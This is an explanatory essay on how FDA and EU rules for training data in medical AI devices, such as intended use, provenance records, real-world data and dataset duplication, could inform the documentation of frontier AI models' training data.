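# What medical device rules on training data teach the documentation of frontier AI models

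## How medical AI devices and general-purpose models are regulated

Medical AI devices are products, often software alone, in which a trained model performs at least one medical function, such as spotting a bleed on a brain scan or estimating a patient's risk of sepsis. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls which of them can be sold. In the European Union (EU), most need a certificate from an outside assessor designated by a member state. Regulators in both places expect the manufacturer to account for the data behind the model, including where they came from and which patients they describe. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised passed 1,200 entries in July 2025 and has grown since.

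General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. Developers of general-purpose models also have duties over training data, but these are newer and less demanding than the duties for medical devices. The EU's rules began to apply in August 2025, and the American rules are state laws. Neither the EU nor any of the states discussed below requires an official to approve the developer's account of its training data before a model is released.

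Regulators have spent longer working out what a useful record of training data contains for medical devices than for general-purpose AI models. Device makers also have a longer history of producing records that fall short of that standard. People who write or check a frontier model's documentation can learn from both the regulators' work and the device makers' shortcomings.

### Datasets and stages of training

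Suppose a company wants software that flags a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray and drafts a sentence for the radiologist's report. It collects 11,000 X-rays from three hospitals and trains the model on 8,000 of them. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the diagnoses that radiologists attached to the images. Engineers use another 1,000 to settle choices that training leaves open, such as how suspicious an image must look before the software flags it. These 9,000 images are the development data. The last 2,000, all from the third hospital, are the test data. The company leaves them unused until the model is finished, then runs the model on them to measure how often it is right. If some of them had been used in development, the score would partly measure how well the model remembered those images.

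The term "validation data" has two meanings. The FDA often uses it for test data, because in device engineering validation means showing that the finished product does its job. Machine learning engineers and the EU's AI Act use it for tuning data, such as the 1,000 tuning images. Readers who see "performance on validation data" therefore have to check whether the result is independent or comes from tuning data, which can make a model look better than it is.

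The X-ray company may well start from a general-purpose model that another firm has trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, and sometimes of images or sound, from a very large collection that the developer has gathered mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as example answers, people's ratings of competing answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. The X-ray company then adapts the model using its own 9,000 development images. It can name the hospital that each of these images came from, but it may know almost nothing about the pretraining data, including whether they contain any images that the third hospital may have put online.

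### The United States: three routes and a stack of guidance

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function, and if it does not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism, as a drug does. Because the definition depends mostly on intended use, the same language model is a device if sold for reading X-rays but not if sold as a writing assistant. In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition, including administrative tools, wellness apps and certain decision aids whose reasoning a clinician can review independently, but it kept software that analyses medical images.

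A manufacturer that needs the FDA's permission to sell a device files one of three main kinds of marketing submission. Most AI-enabled devices have used the 510(k), named after a section of the Act. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale: the intended use is the same, and any technical differences raise no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness. A De Novo request is for products of low or moderate risk that have no such predecessor. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, with conditions that later products of that type must also meet. Other companies can then compare their own products to the new device in a 510(k). IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image, came to market through De Novo in 2018, and a competitor, EyeArt, followed in 2020 with a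 510(k) that compared it to IDx-DR. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. Comparison with another product is not enough for approval, so the manufacturer must prove that its own product is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

None of the three routes has a general regulation that lists what a manufacturer must disclose about training data. That detail is in FDA guidance, which describes the agency's current thinking. Unlike statutes and regulations, guidance does not bind manufacturers, who may satisfy the law in some other way. In practice, firms follow it closely because it helps them predict what reviewers will ask for, and an unanswered request for more information can delay a submission. Draft guidance carries less weight because the FDA publishes it for comment and does not intend anyone to apply it yet.

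The FDA's most detailed text on training data is still a draft, issued in January 2025 as guidance on marketing submissions and lifecycle management for AI-enabled devices. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the FDA had listed the final version among its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The same list includes a first draft of guidance on generative AI. The FDA sometimes misses these goals, and one of the seven final documents on the list was carried over from the year before.

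Guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) is further along. A PCCP is authorised with the device and lists future changes the maker may carry out without a new submission. Congress wrote such plans into the Act in 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers AI-enabled devices on all three routes but is non-binding.

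The newest text, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has the least authority. It is a discussion paper, released on 18 August 2026. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that it consists of 26 questions, on matters that include risk assessment, monitoring after sale and confidential "device master files" for foundation models (the FDA's term for general-purpose models). On the page that introduces the paper, the FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, does not convey what the agency expects in submissions, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The paper is therefore good evidence of the FDA's concerns, but not of its requirements. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

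### The European Union: device law, with the AI Act on top

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers most medical devices, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples such as blood or tissue. Both sort products into classes by risk. Products in all but the lowest classes need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for this purpose. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, suppliers, changes and complaints, and examines the technical documentation. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the EU. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that needs this assessment.

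The MDR and IVDR require clinical evidence but have no article on training data. Article 10 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets rules for the training, validation and test data of "high-risk" AI systems. These rules cover, among other things, the data's origin, preparation and representativeness, meaning how closely the data match the people and settings the system will be used with. They will be legally binding, unlike the FDA's recommendations.

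"High-risk" has a specific legal meaning. An AI system that is itself a device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs a third-party assessment under the MDR or IVDR. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) applies this test to each device class. Devices in class IIa or above under the MDR, and class B or above under the IVDR, meet it. Ordinary class I devices do not, nor does software that a hospital makes for its own use under the device laws' exemption. A product of moderate medical risk can therefore be a high-risk AI system, but this label does not raise its device class.

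The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), joint guidance dated 19 June 2025, explains how the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules fit together. MDCG is the Medical Device Coordination Group, where national device authorities meet. The guidance is not binding, but it is the best account of the overlap available to manufacturers. They may keep one quality system and one technical file, provided these cover both sets of requirements, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during its ordinary device assessment. The file still has to grow. Al-Faruque (2025), in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products*, noted that risk management must now cover fundamental rights and biased data, and that the AI Act's quality system has at least thirteen aspects. Manufacturers must also judge each later change to the product under both laws, because "substantial" means something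 different in each.

Article 10 of the AI Act does not yet bind any device maker. The certification company DQS wrote in March 2026 that AI devices were reaching the market under the MDR and IVDR alone. Under the original AI Act, the high-risk rules for products such as devices would have started on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of the Act. This led to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is dated 8 July 2026 and has been in force since 27 July. The rules now start on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's staff updated in October 2026. OpenRegulatory's explainer gives the old date, although it was published after the change. Devices already on sale when the rules start will be covered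 only if their design later changes significantly.

The more contested question was whether the AI Act should apply to medical devices directly or through device law. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act applies directly to products under Section A, alongside the product law. It mostly does not apply directly to products under Section B, where the product law is supposed to adopt matching requirements over time. The device regulations have been in Section A from the start. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move them to Section B. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) treats this move as central to the package. Parliament voted for the same move on 26 March 2026, during the negotiations on the omnibus, as Medical Device Network reported. The Council, which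 represents the member states, wanted both sets of requirements to apply in parallel, and its position prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe.

As of December 2026, Article 10 will apply directly to devices from August 2028, though the law may change again. Under the omnibus, the Commission can limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection. The December 2025 reform is also still pending. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, Pharmazeutische Zeitung reported. On the same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk. It has a financial interest in the issue because its members earn money from independent assessment. A move to Section B would change which law contains the data requirements, and perhaps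 how far they reach. But Parliament and Council expect Section B laws to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, including Article 10, so the dispute matters less for planning a data file than it may seem.

A more practical worry is whether standards and notified bodies will be ready in time. Harmonised standards are technical documents, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked for them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, one standard, on quality management, was finished and the rest were still in development. The omnibus lets notified bodies with a device designation assess high-risk AI systems, under conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules begin. The notified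 bodies' association, Team-NB, expects that they may need a new designation under the AI Act and that the procedures for it might not open until early 2027.

### General-purpose models: duties without a gate

The AI Act treats general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation, including information on its training data, and give it to the authorities on request. It must also give information about the model to companies that build it into their own systems, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content using a Commission template. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the documentation or inform those companies unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission alone supervises these duties, and for the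 first year it could not fine providers for breaching them. No notified body has to assess a model before it goes on the market, and there are no harmonised standards. European Parliament Research found that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any and was instead directing providers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of compliance.

The United States has no federal equivalent, and most state legislation addresses other matters. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, does require developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their training datasets. California's SB 53, which took effect the same month, addresses catastrophic risk. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but not to describe their datasets. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar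 duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois has a comparable law, SB 315, that starts at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

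## Deciding what use the training data will be judged against

Whether a dataset is good enough depends on what it is for. A device maker settles this early, in a statement of intended use that names the medical purpose, the patients, the operators and the setting. The developer of a general-purpose model usually has no such statement, so anyone documenting its training data has to decide what to judge the data against instead.

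### Why device data rules depend on intended use

Regulators ask for data that are "representative", "relevant" or "fit for purpose", but these terms mean little until someone specifies the group, the task and the purpose. Device rules take all three from the intended use. Article 10 of the AI Act, for example, requires data to be relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's intended purpose.

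The FDA takes the same approach in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient, but Be Prepared to Spend More Time on Design Documentation*, the draft treats bias as a tendency to produce systematically wrong results, which can make a device less safe or effective for all or part of the "intended use population". Without a definition of that population, a reviewer who found that a model does worse on some images than on others could not tell whether the difference matters. Under the FDA's parallel draft on AI in drug submissions, a company defines the question the model will answer, then the context of use, and only then assesses risk and plans its evidence, according to JD Supra's *FDA Issues New Recommendations on Use of AI for Medical Devices, Drugs*.

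IDx-DR, the eye disease software that came to market in 2018, has a narrow use. Health care providers use it to detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy in adults, and its main trial ran at ten primary care sites across the United States (University of Iowa Research Park, 2018). According to Drug Discovery and Development, providers should not use it to look for any other eye condition, or on pregnant patients, because diabetic retinopathy can progress very quickly in pregnancy.

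Each of these limits raises a question about the data that a reviewer can answer from records. Do the images come from people with diabetes in primary care, or from patients at eye hospitals, whose disease is probably more advanced? Did ordinary clinic staff take the pictures, or trained photographers? Did expert graders agree on where "more than mild" begins, and are there enough eyes on both sides of that threshold? A reviewer can also see from the exclusions what the data need not cover. The absence of pregnant patients and glaucoma cases isn't a defect, because the manufacturer does not offer the product for either.

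For a general chatbot, these questions have no single answer. Its users may be children, surgeons or people writing in a second language. One may upload a photograph of an eye, while another may ask for a cover letter, which has no single correct version that an expert panel could supply. A small share of Portuguese text in the training data might be enough for translating menus but far too little for advising patients in Brazil. The developer also cannot call a group's absence from the data harmless, because it has not excluded anyone from the intended users.

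Commercial chatbots fall outside the FDA's remit for now. The Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a firm that prepares device submissions, cites a possible exception. It describes a product from the company UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a language model function that a clinician supervises. The model handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it. Even if the product counts as generative AI, it reached the market with a narrow use.

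### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Most of the debate about applying the FDA's methods to general-purpose models is about whether developers should need official approval before releasing one. People documenting these models don't need to settle that question, but the problem that the models have no defined use comes up repeatedly in the debate.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made the case in favour in *Safe before sale* (2023), based on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review. It concluded that foundation models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous, and that their effects reach across the whole economy. It recommended approval before release, with the burden of proof on the developer. It also recommended compulsory documentation of pretraining and fine-tuning data, overseen in a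 similar way to how the FDA oversees quality management systems.

The institute conceded that medical devices "are not general purpose" and that the FDA mostly assesses them in narrow contexts. It proposed that regulators of the model itself deal with risks that appear in every context or could spread widely, and that sector regulators deal with risks that depend on context. The developer could start its own risk assessment from the uses it foresees. This division is sensible, but some risks will fall on both sides of it. Racial stereotyping, the institute's own example, can come from the training data, the way the developer cleaned them, or the prompts it lets users send.

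The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, took a more cautious view in 2024 after convening specialists on the FDA and on AI policy, who did not always agree. In its memo, AI Now concluded that the FDA's approach works best for applications, which can be tested on whether they do a stated job. For base models, it thought that listing all the possible harms in advance might be impossible, and that financial regulators' handling of systemic risk might be a better guide. It still wanted developers to document base models, including their training data, because nobody can evaluate an application properly without that information. It also wanted evidence that AI products deliver benefits, since regulators cannot weigh harms against unmeasured benefits.

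The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument is the best one against leaving evaluation to the application stage. It is that by the time a downstream company examines a risk, the model may have spread it widely. This is persuasive for dangerous capabilities, which exist whatever a customer plans to build. It is less persuasive for a model's fitness for a particular use, since whether a model reads retinal images well enough matters in practice only once someone proposes to use it for that.

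*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes the FDA's system workable. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test a product before taking a further step, such as releasing it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. With drugs, the regulator can identify the product and its maker, can see that tests are taking place, and knows roughly which harms to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, for instance, and have measures for it. Thousands of patients receive the same molecule or hip implant, so the regulator can pool their experiences.

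Frontier models meet these conditions poorly. Fine-tuning a model, or changing the software around it, can alter its risks, so it is unclear when a modified model becomes a new product or whether a finding about one version holds for another. The companies that deploy a model may make the decisions that matter most for safety, yet lack the expertise and access to test the model. There may also be harms that nobody has thought of, let alone assigned a probability.

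Carpenter and Ezell answer their own objection with the history of drug regulation. In 1906 Congress let the federal government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them, but gave it no veto over new therapeutic drugs. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulators might learn in the same way, although Carpenter and Ezell warn that a gradual approach could fail badly if the worst harms come early. Carpenter pointed out in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that governments can try parts of approval regulation without committing to a whole FDA. Record-keeping is an obvious part to try. AI Now thought that FDA-style documentation would be a large advance even without the rest of approval regulation.

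In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", like an FDA drug. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later partly retracted this. The newsletter Out of Control responded with *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which objected that a pill has a specific use, while a model has an unlimited number of them, most of them safe. Models are often replaced within 10 to 15 months, while a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register. The newsletter also argued that delay causes deaths, since the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after Europe had it and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. It added that approval favours large firms that can afford the paperwork, and that requiring permission for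 a tool that produces speech looks like prior restraint, meaning government control before publication, which the US Constitution rarely allows.

The newsletter counts the lives lost to delay but not the harm that review prevented, so its history cannot show that the FDA did more harm than good. Device law partly answers the speech objection, since it applies only to products that a company offers for a medical purpose. But that answer depends on a stated use, so the objection is strongest against requiring permission to release a whole model. A record of training data avoids prior restraint, because the developer can keep it without needing permission to release the model. Requiring the developer to publish the record could still raise a dispute over compelled speech.

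### How the FDA would handle devices built on general-purpose models

The FDA now faces a version of this problem with the generative AI devices it regulates. In the August 2026 discussion paper, it acknowledges that reviewers have traditionally relied on tests across a representative sample of inputs and outputs, and that generative devices may accept too wide a range of inputs for this to be practical. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency also lists uncertainty about the limits of intended use among the risks. The FDA proposes to evaluate the finished device, as its maker has configured it for real use, and "not the foundation model standing alone". The device master files that the FDA is considering for foundation models could list supported uses, but would not authorise a model for any of them.

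The finished device would be tested much as a doctor is during training, first on benchmarks for particular skills and then under clinical conditions. The FDA reasons that it cannot test software on every possible case, just as examiners do not test a trainee on every possible patient. One of the ten proposed benchmark elements tests whether the device stays within its scope when users push it to do something else, and refusing legitimate requests would also count as failure. A statement of intended use would therefore have to match how the product behaves.

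How much evidence the maker needs could depend on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reproduces several of the FDA's examples:

| What the function does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
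|---|---|---|
| Informs or directs the user | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A function's position on the first axis is a matter of degree. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that a conversation can also begin with general information and drift towards instructions. The FDA is considering whether products for patients carry more risk than those for professionals,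 because patients may be less able to spot a bad answer. Sending either too many or too few people to hospital would be an error.

The scheme is far from complete. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid requires, how the grid relates to the existing device classes, or which functions count as devices. Lenz finds the framework familiar, since the international standard for device risk management, ISO 14971, already combines the probability of harm with its severity. But she argues that acceptance criteria should come from the product's design requirements, and she criticizes the FDA for not explaining how to write those for a generative device. Without that explanation, the problem of undefined use recurs in the design requirements.

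The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to make this trade, and experience with drugs gives some reason for caution. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

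A frontier developer can use the grid before the FDA finishes it. The developer can place individual uses of the model on it, though not the model as a whole. Explaining a drug interaction and sending a prescription belong in different places, even though the same training data may support both. The developer could reasonably be expected to document the medical data in more detail for sending prescriptions.

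### Three ways to set the scope

A documenter can declare a set of foreseeable uses and judge the data against each. This is the closest approach to device practice and the only one that gives "representative" a definite meaning. If a developer advertises its model for tutoring secondary school pupils in India, a reader can ask about the languages, curricula and ages covered in the data, and later about results for particular groups of pupils. The AI Act already requires part of this, since the technical documentation for a general-purpose model must describe the tasks it is meant to perform and the kinds of systems it can be built into.

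A developer that writes its own list of uses may leave out those where the data are poor, or disclaim medical advice while millions of people ask the model for it. The FDA's treatment of disclaimers suggests that the list should include what people can realistically be expected to do with the model, as well as what the terms of service permit. Developers can also revise the list after release, once they have seen how people use the product.

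Developers could instead document training data by hazard, recording whether it could teach the model something dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, and what they did about it. Such hazards do not depend on a declared use, and documenting them fits the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument for controlling widespread risks at the level of the model. A hazard record is also shorter than a record of every use, but it covers only the hazards that someone has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this limitation with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A hazard record also does not show whether the model works well for pupils in India. If it names the most dangerous sources, the developer may have to keep that part confidential.

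The most modest choice is to record facts about the data without claiming that they suit any purpose, and leave that judgment to the companies that build products. The developer states where the data came from, when it collected them, which languages they contain and what it removed. This is close to AI Now's minimum for base models. The facts remain useful when someone invents a new use, and an auditor can check them more easily than a forecast about users. The X-ray company from the previous section could use them to find out whether its test hospital's images might be in the pretraining data.

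However, a developer cannot record every fact about its training data, and its choice of what to record already implies some idea of what the data will be used for. Patient age, for example, is worth recording for X-rays but hardly matters for computer code. Leaving others to judge whether the data are fit for a use also places the burden on companies that, as Carpenter and Ezell warn, may not have the expertise or access to do so.

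Documentation for a frontier model should probably combine these approaches. It can include facts about the whole collection, a hazard assessment for the model, and a fuller account for each use that the developer promotes or knows to be common. The two axes can help decide how full that account should be. The documenter should not move from one kind of claim to another without evidence for the new claim. For example, the documenter can report the share of text in Portuguese without naming a use, but should remove a claim that the data are "representative of Portuguese speakers" unless it names the use.

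## Recording where the data came from

A developer can record where its data came from even if no one has chosen a use for the model yet. This record, known as provenance, covers who supplied the data, how and when the developer obtained them, what rights it had to them, and what it did to them before training. Device makers organise their records around hospitals and patients, but frontier developers start mainly from web pages, so some device fields carry over almost unchanged while others would stay empty.

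### What regulators ask device makers to record

In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected their training and test data. They should name each hospital or other institution and give it an identifier that stays the same throughout the submission. They should also state the period of collection, the size of each dataset, its known limitations and any controls against human error. For data from a clinical study, the protocol shows which patients the researchers included and excluded.

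The X-ray company from the first section might list 5,000 images from hospital A, 4,000 from hospital B and 2,000 from hospital C, each with its dates. If hospital B replaced its scanners in 2022, a reviewer can tell from the dates how many of its images come from the old machines. The fixed identifiers also let the reviewer check that none of the images from hospital C, which supplied the test images, are in the development data.

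A manufacturer that reuses an existing database should explain why the database is appropriate. A hospital's teaching archive, for example, may hold thousands of X-rays of obvious lung collapses but few of the small, doubtful ones that the software most needs to catch.

Many existing databases contain real-world data, which staff or machines collect during ordinary care and billing rather than for a study. The FDA wants an assessment of the relevance and reliability of these data, and explains both terms in its final guidance, *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (December 2025). Relevant data contain the details needed to answer the question, are recent enough to reflect current practice, and come from patients like those the device is meant for. Reliability depends on how people recorded the data, how complete and consistent the data are,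 and whether the manufacturer can trace them. The guidance does not set a minimum score for a dataset. It is mainly about clinical evidence, though the FDA lists training AI devices among the possible uses of real-world data.

Manufacturers often cannot trace data back to their origin, so the FDA allows them to start from the "first instance", meaning the data as the manufacturer first received them. If the manufacturer can read a hospital's own records, tracing starts when someone enters a value. If it has only a cleaned extract, tracing starts with the extract, and the manufacturer should find out what it can about the earlier steps from the company that holds the data. If it can't get the information, it should identify who has it and consider whether they could send it directly to the FDA. The agency does not discourage using such sources, but it warns that the gaps can add uncertainty.

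Under the guidance, a manufacturer should keep a detailed record for inspection, tracing the data from the first instance to the final dataset, and send the FDA a shorter account. The FDA asks for the cover letter to include the source's name, its provider, the version number, the date of extraction and the range of dates covered. These fields would be a good minimum for any register of data sources, medical or not.

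The 2025 draft also includes version control, along with security, under data storage. Hospitals correct and withdraw records, so without dated versions a manufacturer may not know which images a particular model was trained on.

The draft has a separate item for synthetic data, which the FDA defines as data created artificially, such as by statistical modelling or computer simulation. A manufacturer that uses such data should explain fully how it generated the data and why they are fit for purpose. If the X-ray company used a program to draw extra images of rare injuries, it should describe the program and give evidence that the images resemble real injuries closely enough.

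The EU's requirements are shorter but will be binding. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, part of its online guide to the AI Act, data governance must cover collection processes, the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Providers must also assess whether the datasets they need are available, large enough and suitable, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. The article has no list of fields like the FDA's, but the original purpose is a useful addition because it shows when someone is using data in a way that the people described may not have expected.

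### Consent, privacy and missing details

When a hospital takes an X-ray to treat a patient, privacy law determines whether it may later share the image to train a commercial product. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research. Under MDCG 2025-6, the joint EU guidance on devices and the AI Act, data governance should comply fully with the GDPR and be transparent about the purpose for which the data were originally collected. Manufacturers may use certified third parties to verify their data governance.

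HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets hospitals share de-identified records without each patient's permission. To de-identify records, a hospital can remove 18 types of identifier or have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Research on patients may also need approval from an ethics committee, which the FDA calls an institutional review board. When a submission relies on real-world data, the FDA asks for any applicable board approvals and consent documents.

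De-identification can remove the details that a provenance record needs. Under the 18-identifier method, a hospital has to delete most geographic detail smaller than a state and, for most dates linked to a patient, everything but the year. The X-ray company might know that an image dates from 2022 but not whether the hospital took it before or after the new scanners arrived. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe any changes made for privacy, so that a reviewer can tell a deliberate deletion from poor record-keeping. Frontier developers could also describe what they removed when they strip names or account numbers from text.

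### How device makers obtain data

The most direct way to obtain data is through an agreement with a hospital. The contract states which records the hospital will supply and what the manufacturer may do with them. The ethics committee's decision documents the permission, and the hospital's extraction log documents the transfer. A reviewer can compare these documents with the manufacturer's list of sites. This method is slow and favours hospitals with the staff to negotiate and prepare data.

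Public collections are quicker to obtain, and the better ones come with conditions. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes a collection of chest X-rays from more than 220,000 studies at one medical centre. Researchers can use it free after signing an agreement that they will not share the data or try to identify patients, and that they will release their code with any publication. To use the underlying collection, which includes the radiologists' written reports, they must also take a training course. The hospital, the terms and the underlying collection are all on record. A company must still check that the terms allow commercial use, and its images would all come from one centre.

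Companies can also get records from data brokers, which combine and sell data from many hospitals or insurers. The December 2025 guidance may make this easier. According to *Awash in Data* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, manufacturers may not need to provide individually identifiable source data in some device submissions, which would let them use large de-identified registries and claims databases. However, a buyer may know the broker, the version and the extraction date, but not which hospitals the records came from. Frontier developers that license large text collections are in much the same position.

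### Medical datasets that nobody can trace

Some public medical datasets come with almost no record of their origin, and researchers have used them anyway. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined a stroke dataset and a diabetes dataset from Kaggle, a website where people share data and compete to build models. They could not find out when, where, why or how the data were collected, or verify that either dataset was authentic. Both scored 0 out of 9 on a provenance checklist, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where some of the team work.

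The two datasets were nevertheless used in 125 published studies of models that predict disease. Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models had been in clinical use, and one was cited in a medical device patent. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reported that another 11 were built into computer or phone tools, and that two of these tools, both stroke risk calculators, were still publicly accessible. These findings show that peer review often failed to stop studies whose data had no stated source, but they don't show that a regulator authorised a device built on either dataset.

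A third Kaggle dataset supposedly contained photographs of stroke patients. It included people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial weakness, along with film stars and politicians, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). Adrian Barnett, a statistician on Gibson's team, told Kaggle the dataset was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle left it up. Barnett then traced four of the photographs to a Canadian dental journal. Kaggle removed the dataset after the journal complained about copyright.

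The page now shows an error message with no explanation, so someone who had recorded only a link would have lost the source description and would not know why the data had disappeared. A register should keep its own dated copy of the description and licence, and someone should check periodically for withdrawals. Widely used datasets need these checks too. Retraction Watch found a preprint that defended using the tabular stroke dataset on the grounds that more than 100 papers had already used it. The preprint had taken that figure from Barnett's work criticising the dataset.

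Even well-documented datasets can become hard to trace once people combine them. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) found vague licences, duplicates and missing descriptions among medical image datasets on sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured duplication on a much larger scale, across 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. They reduced each scan to a coarse grid of 4,096 cells, marked each cell as brighter or darker than the scan's median, and compared the resulting patterns. They also adapted the method to particular datasets and traced some overlaps by hand.

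The researchers found 118,487 duplicate pairs. Removing the extra copies left 524,250 scans, only 7.2% fewer than before, but the overlap involved many datasets. When the researchers counted the 782 datasets from one repository, OpenNeuro, as a single dataset, 136 of the remaining 253 overlapped at least partly with another. For example, one set of liver scans went into two larger collections, and both went into a third.

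The true number of duplicates is probably higher. In a manual check, 989 of 1,000 pairs that the pattern comparison had flagged were real duplicates, but so were 974 of 4,000 pairs that it had not flagged. Many of the missed pairs were different versions of the same scan. Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude that comparing images after the fact cannot replace a record of origin, since a match does not show which dataset copied from which. They propose a short machine-readable record called MAP. For each dataset, it lists the parent datasets, whether the new one reuses all or part of them, what its makers changed, and the licence. For the whole collection, it also records known overlaps and what the curators did about them.

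### What a frontier developer can record

MAP could describe a text corpus with few changes, because frontier developers also combine datasets that other people have already combined. For each dataset, they can record the five fields from the FDA's cover letter, the licence or contract, and the parent datasets. Web pages need two more levels of detail.

The first is the individual document. When a crawler downloads a page, it can save the address, the time and a digital fingerprint of the content. These records take up little space, even for a large corpus. Seven trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, would make about 7 billion documents at 1,000 tokens each. At 200 bytes per record, the full list would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. However, the address shows where the crawler found a text, and the site's owner may not have written it.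 Hundreds of sites may have copied the same news article, and a page with today's date may contain a text from 1998.

The second level is the web domain, such as a newspaper's site or a forum. The developer can record who operates the domain, how many tokens it contributed, its terms of use and its robots.txt file, where the operator lists pages that crawlers should avoid. The domain is the closest equivalent to the FDA's named hospital because it usually has an identifiable operator. But a forum's operator may know little about its millions of authors and may not own what they wrote, whereas hospitals create their own X-rays and keep records about the patients.

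The FDA's "first instance" concept works well for web data. The developer's records begin with the crawl, or with the copy it received if another organisation did the crawling. The developer can document everything after that point and state that it does not know the earlier history.

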